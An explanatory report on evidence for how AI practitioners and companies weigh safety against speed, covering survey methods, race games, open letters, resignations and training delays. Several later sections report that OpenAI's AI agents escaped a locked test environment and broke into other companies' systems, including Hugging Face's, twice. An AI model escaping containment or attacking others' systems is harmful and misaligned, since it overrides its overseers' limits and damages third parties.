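A low rate for waiting alone could mean that an engineer fears losing the lead, or that she thinks her company's delay protects nobody if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the same week. The survey could distinguish these explanations by stating both the risk from her own company's models and the risk from all companies' models.

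### Whether the format makes people more honest

Choice experiments should produce less social desirability bias than direct questions. A respondent who picks a risky plan can justify the choice by pointing to another feature, such as better test coverage. Because many features change at once, she may also not notice which one interests the researchers.

Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested whether varying many features at once reduces this bias. They ran two studies, one on environmental conservation and one on candidates for Congress. Some respondents saw pairs in which every feature varied at random. Others saw pairs that differed only in the sensitive feature, which made its importance obvious. A control condition accounted for the extra attention people pay to the only feature that varies. The fully random design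 appeared to reduce the bias by about two-thirds of the sensitive feature's average effect on choices. For example, if that feature changed the chance of choosing an option by 12 percentage points, the reduction would be about 8 points. This does not mean the design removed two-thirds of the bias. Horiuchi and colleagues call their results exploratory and note that they depend somewhat on the statistical model.

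Dahl (2018), in *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, found no such benefit. He randomly assigned 7,059 people to three conjoint designs that varied how conspicuous the sensitive features were and how much room respondents had to justify an inappropriate answer. The designs changed what respondents thought the study was about, but their preferences did not detectably differ. Respondents may have had little to hide, or they may have hidden their preferences equally well in all three designs.

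The advantage is probably modest for AI practitioners, because an AI engineer would notice incident risk no matter how many other attributes were listed with it. The format also lacks the mathematical protection of randomized response, since the data contain each person's actual choices. A manager who obtained an employee's ten answers could see whether she always chose the faster plan.

### Imagined and real choices

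Even honest respondents may be wrong about what they would do. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real.

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had people choose between their own financial gain and another person's welfare. Participants were significantly more likely to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was imagined, according to a summary by the team's research unit (CBSU, *what we say and what we do*, 2012). If AI executives behave similarly, a survey of hypothetical choices overstates how long they would wait to reduce risk. For example, if the coefficient for risk were 0.10 in real choices instead of 0.20, and the coefficient for delay were unchanged, the exchange rate would fall from the survey's five weeks per point to two and a half.

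A second study by the same team offers a partial remedy. Each time the researchers added context to the hypothetical question, answers moved closer to what people did in the real situation. A table of five short lines gives little context, so a better survey might also tell respondents which test the model failed, that a large customer has threatened to leave, and that the team has worked weekends for two months to meet the date.

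Later work by Dries Bostyn and others found another, different kind of gap. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, people facing a real dilemma attend more to outcomes and less to absolute principles. That could make AI practitioners either more or less cautious than their survey answers suggest. An engineer might say in a survey that nobody should ever release a model with a known fault, and then release one because she expects it to help millions of patients. Her colleague, who expects the model to cause a disaster, might break a promise to investors and hold it back.

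Hypothetical bias may distort comparisons within a survey less than the rates themselves. If people exaggerate their patience by the same factor whether or not the rival waits, the true rates might be two and a half weeks and one week instead of five and two, but the rival's decision would have the same proportional effect. The factor could easily differ, though, because most practitioners have seen a rival release a model on schedule and few have seen all the companies wait.

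### Software developers and a code of ethics

The closest experiment with technical staff used vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation that end in a decision. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They switched from interviews to an online questionnaire because the software researchers they first interviewed did not openly discuss their own ethical decisions.

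Respondents imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and made decisions in 11 situations, most based on questions developers had posted online. In each, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and saw a short version of it. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals.

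With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code of ethics with a general appeal to ethics. It cannot show the effect of either compared with no mention of ethics.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced emissions only during official tests. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write software like this. But 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so at least 37 people gave both answers. A survey that asked only about the importance of ethics would not have revealed this, just as the question about giving safety research more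 priority does not reveal what researchers would give up for it.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them would have written the software, compared with about 27 percent of the other students. Knowing the story may have made those 19 more careful, or helped them recognize which answer looked bad.

McNamara and colleagues measured intentions, so hypothetical bias applies here too. Because each vignette had fixed details, the results don't show how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. A version for AI practitioners could keep the realistic story but vary the length of the delay and the size of the risk.

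### Games about an AI race

Laboratory games measure choices that affect what players earn, rather than stated intentions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one such game, run by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. The 338 participants came from Prolific, and 44 percent of them were from South Africa. Nothing suggests that they built AI. They were paid £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

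Players worked in pairs, each representing a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player in front won £2, or each got £1 in a tie. A winner who had played Unsafe might then lose everything. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

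Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The team had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' willingness to gamble, which the team measured separately, did not predict their choices.

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, both players could expect to earn far more by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe. But a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would have a 90 percent chance of winning the whole £2 prize. Players therefore had good reason to distrust each other.

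The clearest pattern in the data is that people copied their rivals, though the team found this only in exploratory analyses. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The effect in the title is less certain. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

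The game also leaves out the risk to other people that makes AI safety a moral question. If a player chose Unsafe and had a setback, only that player's bonus suffered.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as replacements for human participants, and the results are not evidence about what the people who build such models would do.

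AI company staff have played at least one kind of race game, with no money at stake. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies. Groups from AI companies played four of the sessions, and most participants in at least ten worked in AI development or governance. Teams playing companies typically stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

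That resembles what critics suspect of real companies, but the players were acting, and the rules set conditions for winning. An engineer who plays a ruthless chief executive may be showing what she thinks chief executives are like, not what she would do herself. The evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators who helped design the game. They had written records for only 17 sessions, and they do not report the AI company groups separately.

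### What real stakes could add

Researchers could invite AI company employees to play a race game with real money at stake, in which a setback destroys a donation to a children's hospital instead of the player's own winnings. They could let only some pairs sign a binding agreement to play Safe before the game starts. Comparing those pairs with the rest would show how many people want to slow down only if their rival does.

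Real stakes could also make a choice experiment more credible. Researchers could pay each respondent a $50 fee and let them give up any part of it to fund independent testing of AI models. Respondents who say they care about safety but keep the whole fee would at least show that their concern has a limit. The researchers could add a real delay by offering a larger donation if a respondent agrees to receive the fee five weeks late.

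Such stakes are tiny, however. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year makes $50 in about 12 minutes, and might give it up just to feel generous or look good to the researchers. If a five-week delay would cost a company $5 billion, its chief executive faces a stake 100 million times as large. Researchers could repeat the experiment with $5 and $500 to see whether people become less willing to pay for safety as the price rises, but going from $500 to $5 billion would still mean extrapolating by a factor of ten million.

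The decisions also differ in kind. A chief executive who delays a model is spending investors' money and must defend the choice to a board, while a survey respondent who gives away $50 doesn't have to justify it to anyone. Giving money to a testing organisation may also reflect ordinary generosity. Even a practitioner who opposes every slowdown might donate the full fee if she thinks good tests would let companies release models sooner.

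A company could give employees a reason to think hard about each plan, without paying them, by telling them that it will use their answers to decide how long to test the next model. But this would also give them a reason to exaggerate. An engineer who wants six weeks of testing and expects her colleagues to ask for two might choose as if she wanted twelve.

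## What employees do: open letters, anonymous signatures and resignations

Some employees of AI companies have, on their own initiative, given up far more for safety than the $50 a researcher might give survey respondents to spend on it. Others have only signed an open letter, and many of those withheld their names. Such behaviour is better evidence than a survey answer when it requires a real sacrifice, because someone who merely wants to look responsible will usually choose something easier.

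### Acts ranked by cost

| Act | What it can cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter anonymously, with the employer's approval | A minute, and a small risk of exposure | Agreement with the wording |
| Signing by name, with the employer's approval | Little; it may even please a manager | Agreement, or a wish to fit in |
| Signing anonymously, against the employer's wishes | The job, if the list leaks | Enough concern to take that risk |
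| Signing by name, against the employer's wishes | A promotion, perhaps the job | Concern that outweighs the manager's displeasure |
| Going on strike | Pay, perhaps the job | Willingness to stop work alongside colleagues |
| Resigning after shares vest | Salary and future shares | Unwillingness to go on working there |
| Resigning before shares vest | Salary, future shares and shares almost earned | The same, at a higher price |

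The order is approximate because the same act is a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. An engineer who has already sold shares worth millions can resign more easily than a colleague whose visa depends on the job.

Far fewer employees take part when protest requires more personal sacrifice. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google eventually gave up the contract. Fortune (2026) described the Maven protest in May 2026, when Google DeepMind staff who objected to military contracts were voting on a union and discussing strikes, which could include refusing to work on the Gemini assistant. One employee hoped the union would help the company's leaders "grow a spine", but would speak only anonymously.

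Acts that require little sacrifice therefore give weak evidence about many people, while those that require a lot give strong evidence about very few. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would accept a long delay for safety. If 12 percent of them and 8 percent of the others sign a letter, 36 of the 92 signatories would accept the delay. That is 39 percent, not much higher than the 30 percent among all employees. If three of the 300 and none of the others resign over safety, an observer can be confident about those three but cannot identify the other 297.

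### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Staff of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Their one request is that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They write that society "may need the option to buy time". They do not ask any company to slow down, and they give no date or level of risk at which one should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

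A signature is therefore weaker evidence of how someone would trade safety against speed than an answer to the 2023 survey question about the preferred pace of AI progress. An engineer who would not accept a day's delay under present conditions could still want the tools to exist. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing a particular view of the dangers. This probably increased the number of signatures.

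Seventy signatories left comments, reproduced in akrolsmir's copy of the list, and their views differed widely. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI development would mean.

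Counting all five as supporters of a slowdown would misclassify at least some of them. The comments also cannot show how common each view was, because 94 percent of signatories left none.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed. Their employees had little reason to fear punishment for signing, and some may have felt that their managers expected it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair objection to executives, though the two-company game shows how an executive could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race. It does not apply to most of the signatories, who have no power to stop their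 company's AI development.

The list had 1,134 signatories when akrolsmir copied it late on 28 July. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day, and by 2 August it had 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. About 86 percent of those names were there on the first day, so many people probably signed before their companies announced their support. They may still have known that their leaders approved. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were both on the list.

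A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Some people may have signed because that news shocked them, and might have ignored the same letter in May.

Outsiders can check the named signatures to some extent, since colleagues would notice a false name. For anonymous signatures, the list gives only an employer, so readers have to trust the organisers. The organisers knew the identity of at least one pseudonymous signatory. The OpenAI employee known online as Roon wrote that he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

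### The people who did not sign

Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name, which may also have picked up mentions in comments. LinkedIn data depends on what people write in their profiles. The Google DeepMind share is the number of signatures from all of Google, including one from a security officer at Google Cloud, divided by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. Google as a whole has about 187,000 employees (Lee, 2026), so the 199 signatures represent only 0.1 percent of its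 staff.

The 90 percent of Anthropic's staff in the first row who did not sign the letter did not necessarily oppose it. Many may not have heard of it in time, and others may never sign petitions. Some may have refused because they found the wording too weak, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was not invited to sign and accused the letter of "softpedaling" the danger. A signature count cannot distinguish these employees from someone who opposed any slowdown.

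The signature count would be much easier to interpret if we knew how many people the organisers invited to sign. Mowshowitz suspects that they concentrated on senior staff, and the list does begin with chief scientists and company founders. If they had reached only a quarter of Anthropic's employees by that evening, the 546 signatures would represent 39 percent of those asked, compared with 9.8 percent of all employees. A survey team would publish the number of people invited as well as the number who responded, but the organisers of a letter have no reason to, because they aim to persuade a government.

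The letter was also meant to show employees what their colleagues think. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in rival companies, and in China, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. If they are right, the letter may have changed the opinions that a later survey would measure. For example, an engineer who thought she was alone in wanting a slower pace could learn from the letter that hundreds of colleagues at least wanted the option.

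### Who signed anonymously

Of the 1,134 signatories on the copy of 28 July, 267 withheld their names. A count by employer gives these figures:

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

The share of signatures that are anonymous is twice as high at Google as at OpenAI, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Meta's figure is much less reliable, because it would have risen to 26 percent if five of the named signers had signed anonymously.

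Fear of the employer could explain the difference between Google and OpenAI, but not why Meta had one of the lowest shares of anonymous signatures. Google does not appear to have endorsed the letter, so its staff had less assurance than people at OpenAI that signing was safe. But on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If people signed anonymously because they feared their employer, Meta should have had one of the highest shares.

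It is just as puzzling that 128 Anthropic employees signed the letter anonymously, since the company's chief executive and several founders had signed it. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or calls from journalists. Foreign employees may have worried less about their managers than about the US government, which had so far opposed most AI rules. A larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so Anthropic's signatories may also include more people who agreed with the letter but dislike making public statements.

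The anonymous share can also understate fear, because the most frightened employees don't sign at all. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees who support a letter. At the first, where signing feels safe, 80 sign by name and 20 anonymously. At the second, 80 are too afraid to sign even anonymously, 16 sign by name and 4 sign anonymously. At both companies, 20 percent of the signatures are anonymous. This could explain Meta's low share.

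Anonymous signatories were also less likely to comment. Only 5 of the 267 did (2 percent), compared with 65 of the 867 named signatories (7 percent). They may have feared that their style or some detail would identify them, or they may have cared less. The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking anonymous signatories to choose a reason for anonymity, such as their employer, privacy or immigration status. With 267 answers, that one question would have been more informative than the comparison between companies.

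### A letter against the employer's interest

In an earlier letter, employees asked for something that could cost their employers money. In February 2026, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over uses of AI that Anthropic had refused to allow. In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of both companies asked their leaders to refuse too, objecting to domestic mass surveillance and to weapons that kill without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their view that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Each company was in a position like company A's in the two-company game, and the letter was meant to show that the other company's staff would support restraint.

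By 27 February the letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI, according to Lee. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total at almost a thousand.

The organisers verified that signers worked at the companies, allowed anonymous signatures, and had a rule that anonymous signers' data would be deleted. Deletion protects these signers better than a promise of confidentiality, because anyone who later breaks into the records will find nothing about them. But it also prevents anyone from auditing the anonymous signatures or asking those signers why they withheld their names.

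When Engadget counted, about half of the signatories were anonymous, twice the share for the July letter. Google staff made up most of the February list, and they had withheld their names more often than other signatories in July, which could explain part of the difference. But it cannot explain the whole difference. If 225 of 450 signatories were anonymous, and 400 were from Google and 50 from OpenAI, then at least 175 of the Google signatories were anonymous, even if everyone from OpenAI was. That is 44 percent of the Google signatories, compared with 35 percent in July.

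This is better evidence of fear of the employer than the differences between companies in July, because it compares staff of the same company. It is still not conclusive, because different people signed the two letters, and the deletion rule may have attracted cautious people who would not otherwise have signed. They may also have feared the Pentagon more than Google.

Other letters show a similar pattern. Nearly half of the signatories of *A Right to Warn*, which criticised AI companies' confidentiality agreements, withheld their names. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning their chief executive about the company's approach to AI, and none of their names was public (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). But the organisers may have decided to withhold everyone's names, in which case we can't infer anything from this about individual signatories.

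Fortune's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported in March that staff of the two companies had sided with Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute over the military use of AI. Supporting a competitor is stronger evidence of principle than signing a letter that one's own chief executive has signed. But neither this support nor the February letter was about speed, and an engineer who would resign before building a weapon might still be willing to release a chatbot after a week of testing.

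### Resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, employees have to stay for six months before any equity vests, so he lost his by leaving. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation.

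The timing makes his resignation unusually good evidence of sincerity. If he had only wanted to leave, he could have waited two months and taken the shares with him. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably kept their vested stock. How much he gave up overall is still hard to quantify, because he still owns equity in OpenAI and the attention his resignation attracted could lead to other work.

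Coxon's resignation also doesn't show at what rate he would trade speed for safety. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". In his resignation post, he urged other researchers to consider calling "for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He was unwilling to keep working under the existing conditions, but we don't know whether a delay of three months or three years would have changed his mind.

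Coxon had signed the July letter by name, without a comment, as had hundreds of other Anthropic employees. Nothing on the list distinguished him from them, but within six weeks he alone was prepared to give up his equity. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety research teams at Anthropic, had also signed. Both publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not resign. People with similar beliefs about the risk can therefore act differently, perhaps because they disagree about whether a safety researcher does more good inside the company or outside it. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, resignations by junior staff are a poor guide to opinion at the top, but his claim is an estimate of colleagues' views and has the weaknesses of such estimates.

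Earlier departures are just as hard to aggregate. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026, at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes ethical concerns as a shared motive but notes that their exact reasons varied.

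A dozen such cases would be less than 0.05 percent of the roughly 26,000 people in Trask's count. They prove that some employees care enough to leave, but they are almost no evidence about the rest. Journalists also hear about people who announce their reasons, and not about an engineer who leaves quietly for the same reason or one who stays because he is content. The number of views a post gets measures public interest rather than agreement among staff. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and Leike's had 6.1 million, but Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, including a growing backlash against data centres.

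Resignations can make later surveys misleading. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees would accept a long delay, and 60 of them leave because the company refuses one. The share of employees who would accept a long delay falls from 30 percent to about 26 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who surveyed the company before and after might conclude that employees had become less concerned about safety.

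Companies could learn more from their own records, though few would want to publish the results. They know when each employee's shares vest and when that employee leaves. If people who cite safety in exit interviews tend to leave just after a vesting date, that would show how many were willing to stay a few more months for the money.

### A promise to stop if others stop

In May 2026, the post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier AI company made the same promise. They could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or doing only safety research. The companies would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

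Researchers would pledge under their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless enough people joined. Until then, a website would show only the number of pledges at each company, with company names hidden too. The proposal begins with a survey to find out which values of *N* and *K* people would accept and what would stop them from joining.

A letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" combines people who would slow down alone, people who would do so only with their rivals, and people who merely want the option. The pledge would separate the second group from the third, and the survey could show how many others each person needs. Suppose the researchers at one company gave these answers:

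| Pledges required at every company (*N*) | Researchers at this company who would pledge |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 120 |
| 500 | 600 |

With *N* at 50 or 200, this company would get too few pledges, and outsiders might conclude that hardly anyone there was willing to stop. With *N* at 500, it would get 100 more than it needed. The researchers are equally concerned about safety in every row, and only their confidence that others would stop with them changes. Varying *K* would show how long a stoppage they would accept, which no letter or published survey of practitioners has measured, but not how much risk they expected those months to remove.

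The expected cost of a pledge, however, depends on how likely people think it is that enough others will join. For an engineer who earns $500,000 a year, three months without pay would cost $125,000. If she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that enough people will join, the expected cost of pledging is $2,500, plus any harm she fears from a leak. At a 50 percent chance, it is $62,500. Early pledges could therefore cost little more than signatures. Pledges would be most informative when the published numbers approached the threshold, because anyone who was not serious would then have a strong reason to withdraw. The proposal allows people to revoke a pledge if their circumstances change.

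Nobody appears to have run either the survey or the pledge. The proposer could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it up. The proposer also knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address, so confirming that people work at a company without alerting it remains an unsolved problem. Employees on H-1B visas would risk more than their colleagues, because they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Requiring *N* people at every company also lets the company with the least willing staff block the pledge. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing from the July letter, so a pledge with the same supporters would have failed however small *N* was.

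The number of people who stop working may matter less than who they are. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes looking for a way to pressure Google after it ignored a large petition. The writer thought the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might listen if about ten people who were hard to replace were ready to go. Ten such people could delay a model for longer than 500 of their colleagues could, but their pledges would show far less about how much delay the rest of the staff would accept.

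## What companies and their executives do: delays, testing time and lobbying

The chief executive of an AI company can delay a model without waiting for pledges from hundreds of colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026. Such delays can be expensive, so they could be good evidence of how executives weigh safety against speed. But companies delay models for many reasons, and outsiders usually learn only the reason the company gives.

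### How much a delay can reveal

Companies announce how long they will delay a model but not how much they expect the delay to reduce risk, so outsiders cannot calculate how many weeks of delay they accept per percentage point of risk removed. Choice experiments measure this kind of exchange rate. Suppose a company's leaders delay a model by six weeks to reduce the chance of a serious incident. They accept at least three weeks of delay per point if they expect a reduction of 2 percentage points, and at least twelve weeks per point if they expect a reduction of only half a point.

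Outsiders would also have to know what else the company gained from the delay. If better protection against theft was worth four of the six weeks on commercial grounds alone, only two weeks were a sacrifice for safety, and the rate in the first example falls from three weeks per point to one week per point. If the company had no spare chips until January, it would have waited anyway, so outsiders can't infer its priorities from the delay.

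A refusal to delay gives an upper limit instead. Leaders who turn down a six-week delay for a 2-point reduction would accept less than three weeks per point, but this limit applies only to the competition they face at the time. As in the two-company game, they might accept far more if their rivals also waited.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

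Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if the whole delay carried through to the model's release. It could also lose a lot of revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over nine months, or about $850 million a week. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1 billion.

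The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic put off a training run but continued its research, so its methods can keep improving. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week.

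Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's place in the race and Lifland was estimating when dangerous systems will arrive. An executive may sincerely feel that he has given up six weeks, even if dangerous systems arrive only a few days later as a result. The delay could still reduce risk by more than those few days alone would, because Anthropic's security and alignment staff get the full six weeks to work.

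Security is also the clearest commercial motive. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without paying Anthropic, so even a company indifferent to public safety would want to prevent theft. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors before selling shares to the public, also describes a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one. According to EconoTimes' summary, the prospectus attributes the delay to the risk of theft and does not mention alignment. It also warns that safety measures may slow Anthropic relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which makes this warning more credible than the same words in an essay, although prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks.

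In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a user called Archimedes suggested that the pause might have happened anyway as part of a natural cycle, if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computing power for the next stage of their training. Another user, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if employees know the original schedule. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', and it could let them inspect that schedule and publish what they find.

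A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought that companies were now losing less ground to competitors when they slowed down. OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its own safety problems, and Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because American ones had made it harder to train rival models on their outputs. If this is right, Anthropic gave up less of its lead in November than it would have in the spring, and the delay may reflect a change in the race more than a change in the company's priorities.

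### Waiting alone and waiting by law

Anthropic announced two other restrictions. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause reduces revenue immediately, but it does not by itself prevent the company from using a finished model in its own research. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait slows research but need not reduce sales.

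The 14-day wait could slow progress more than the six-week delay because it applies to every such model. Lifland projects that keeping to it throughout the coming acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

Amodei also proposed a law that would make every frontier company wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Taken at face value, he would accept a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days if his rivals had to observe it too. Executives rarely give numbers for both a unilateral and a coordinated slowdown, and his are consistent with wanting to go slower but fearing to do so alone. They are still weak evidence of the exact difference, because the 14 days already bind Anthropic, at least for now, while the 60 to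 90 days would bind it only if Congress passed the law. Amodei did not say how much risk he expected either wait to remove.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down after its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August the company said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described it as a pause in frontier training, with resources moving to safety. The difference between a slowdown and a pause matters because a company that halts its largest run gives up much more than one that trains at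 nine-tenths of its usual speed.

In September OpenAI paused training a second time after its agents escaped again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the security upgrades made after the first escape were insufficient. A week later, *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped plans to release a model called Astra over safety concerns. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that was the same model, OpenAI had postponed it by a matter of weeks.

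These pauses are weaker evidence of a company's priorities than Anthropic's delay, even if they lasted longer. A company that cared only about profit would also stop to repair a test environment whose agents were attacking other firms, to avoid lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. The second pause is more interesting because OpenAI had continued or resumed some training before its security was good enough. Either it misjudged the repairs or it was in a hurry, and its conduct doesn't show which.

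Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote around this time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). This is a frank admission about his own company, but a company that has to slow down anyway benefits if its rivals do the same, so self-interest could have led him to the same public position.

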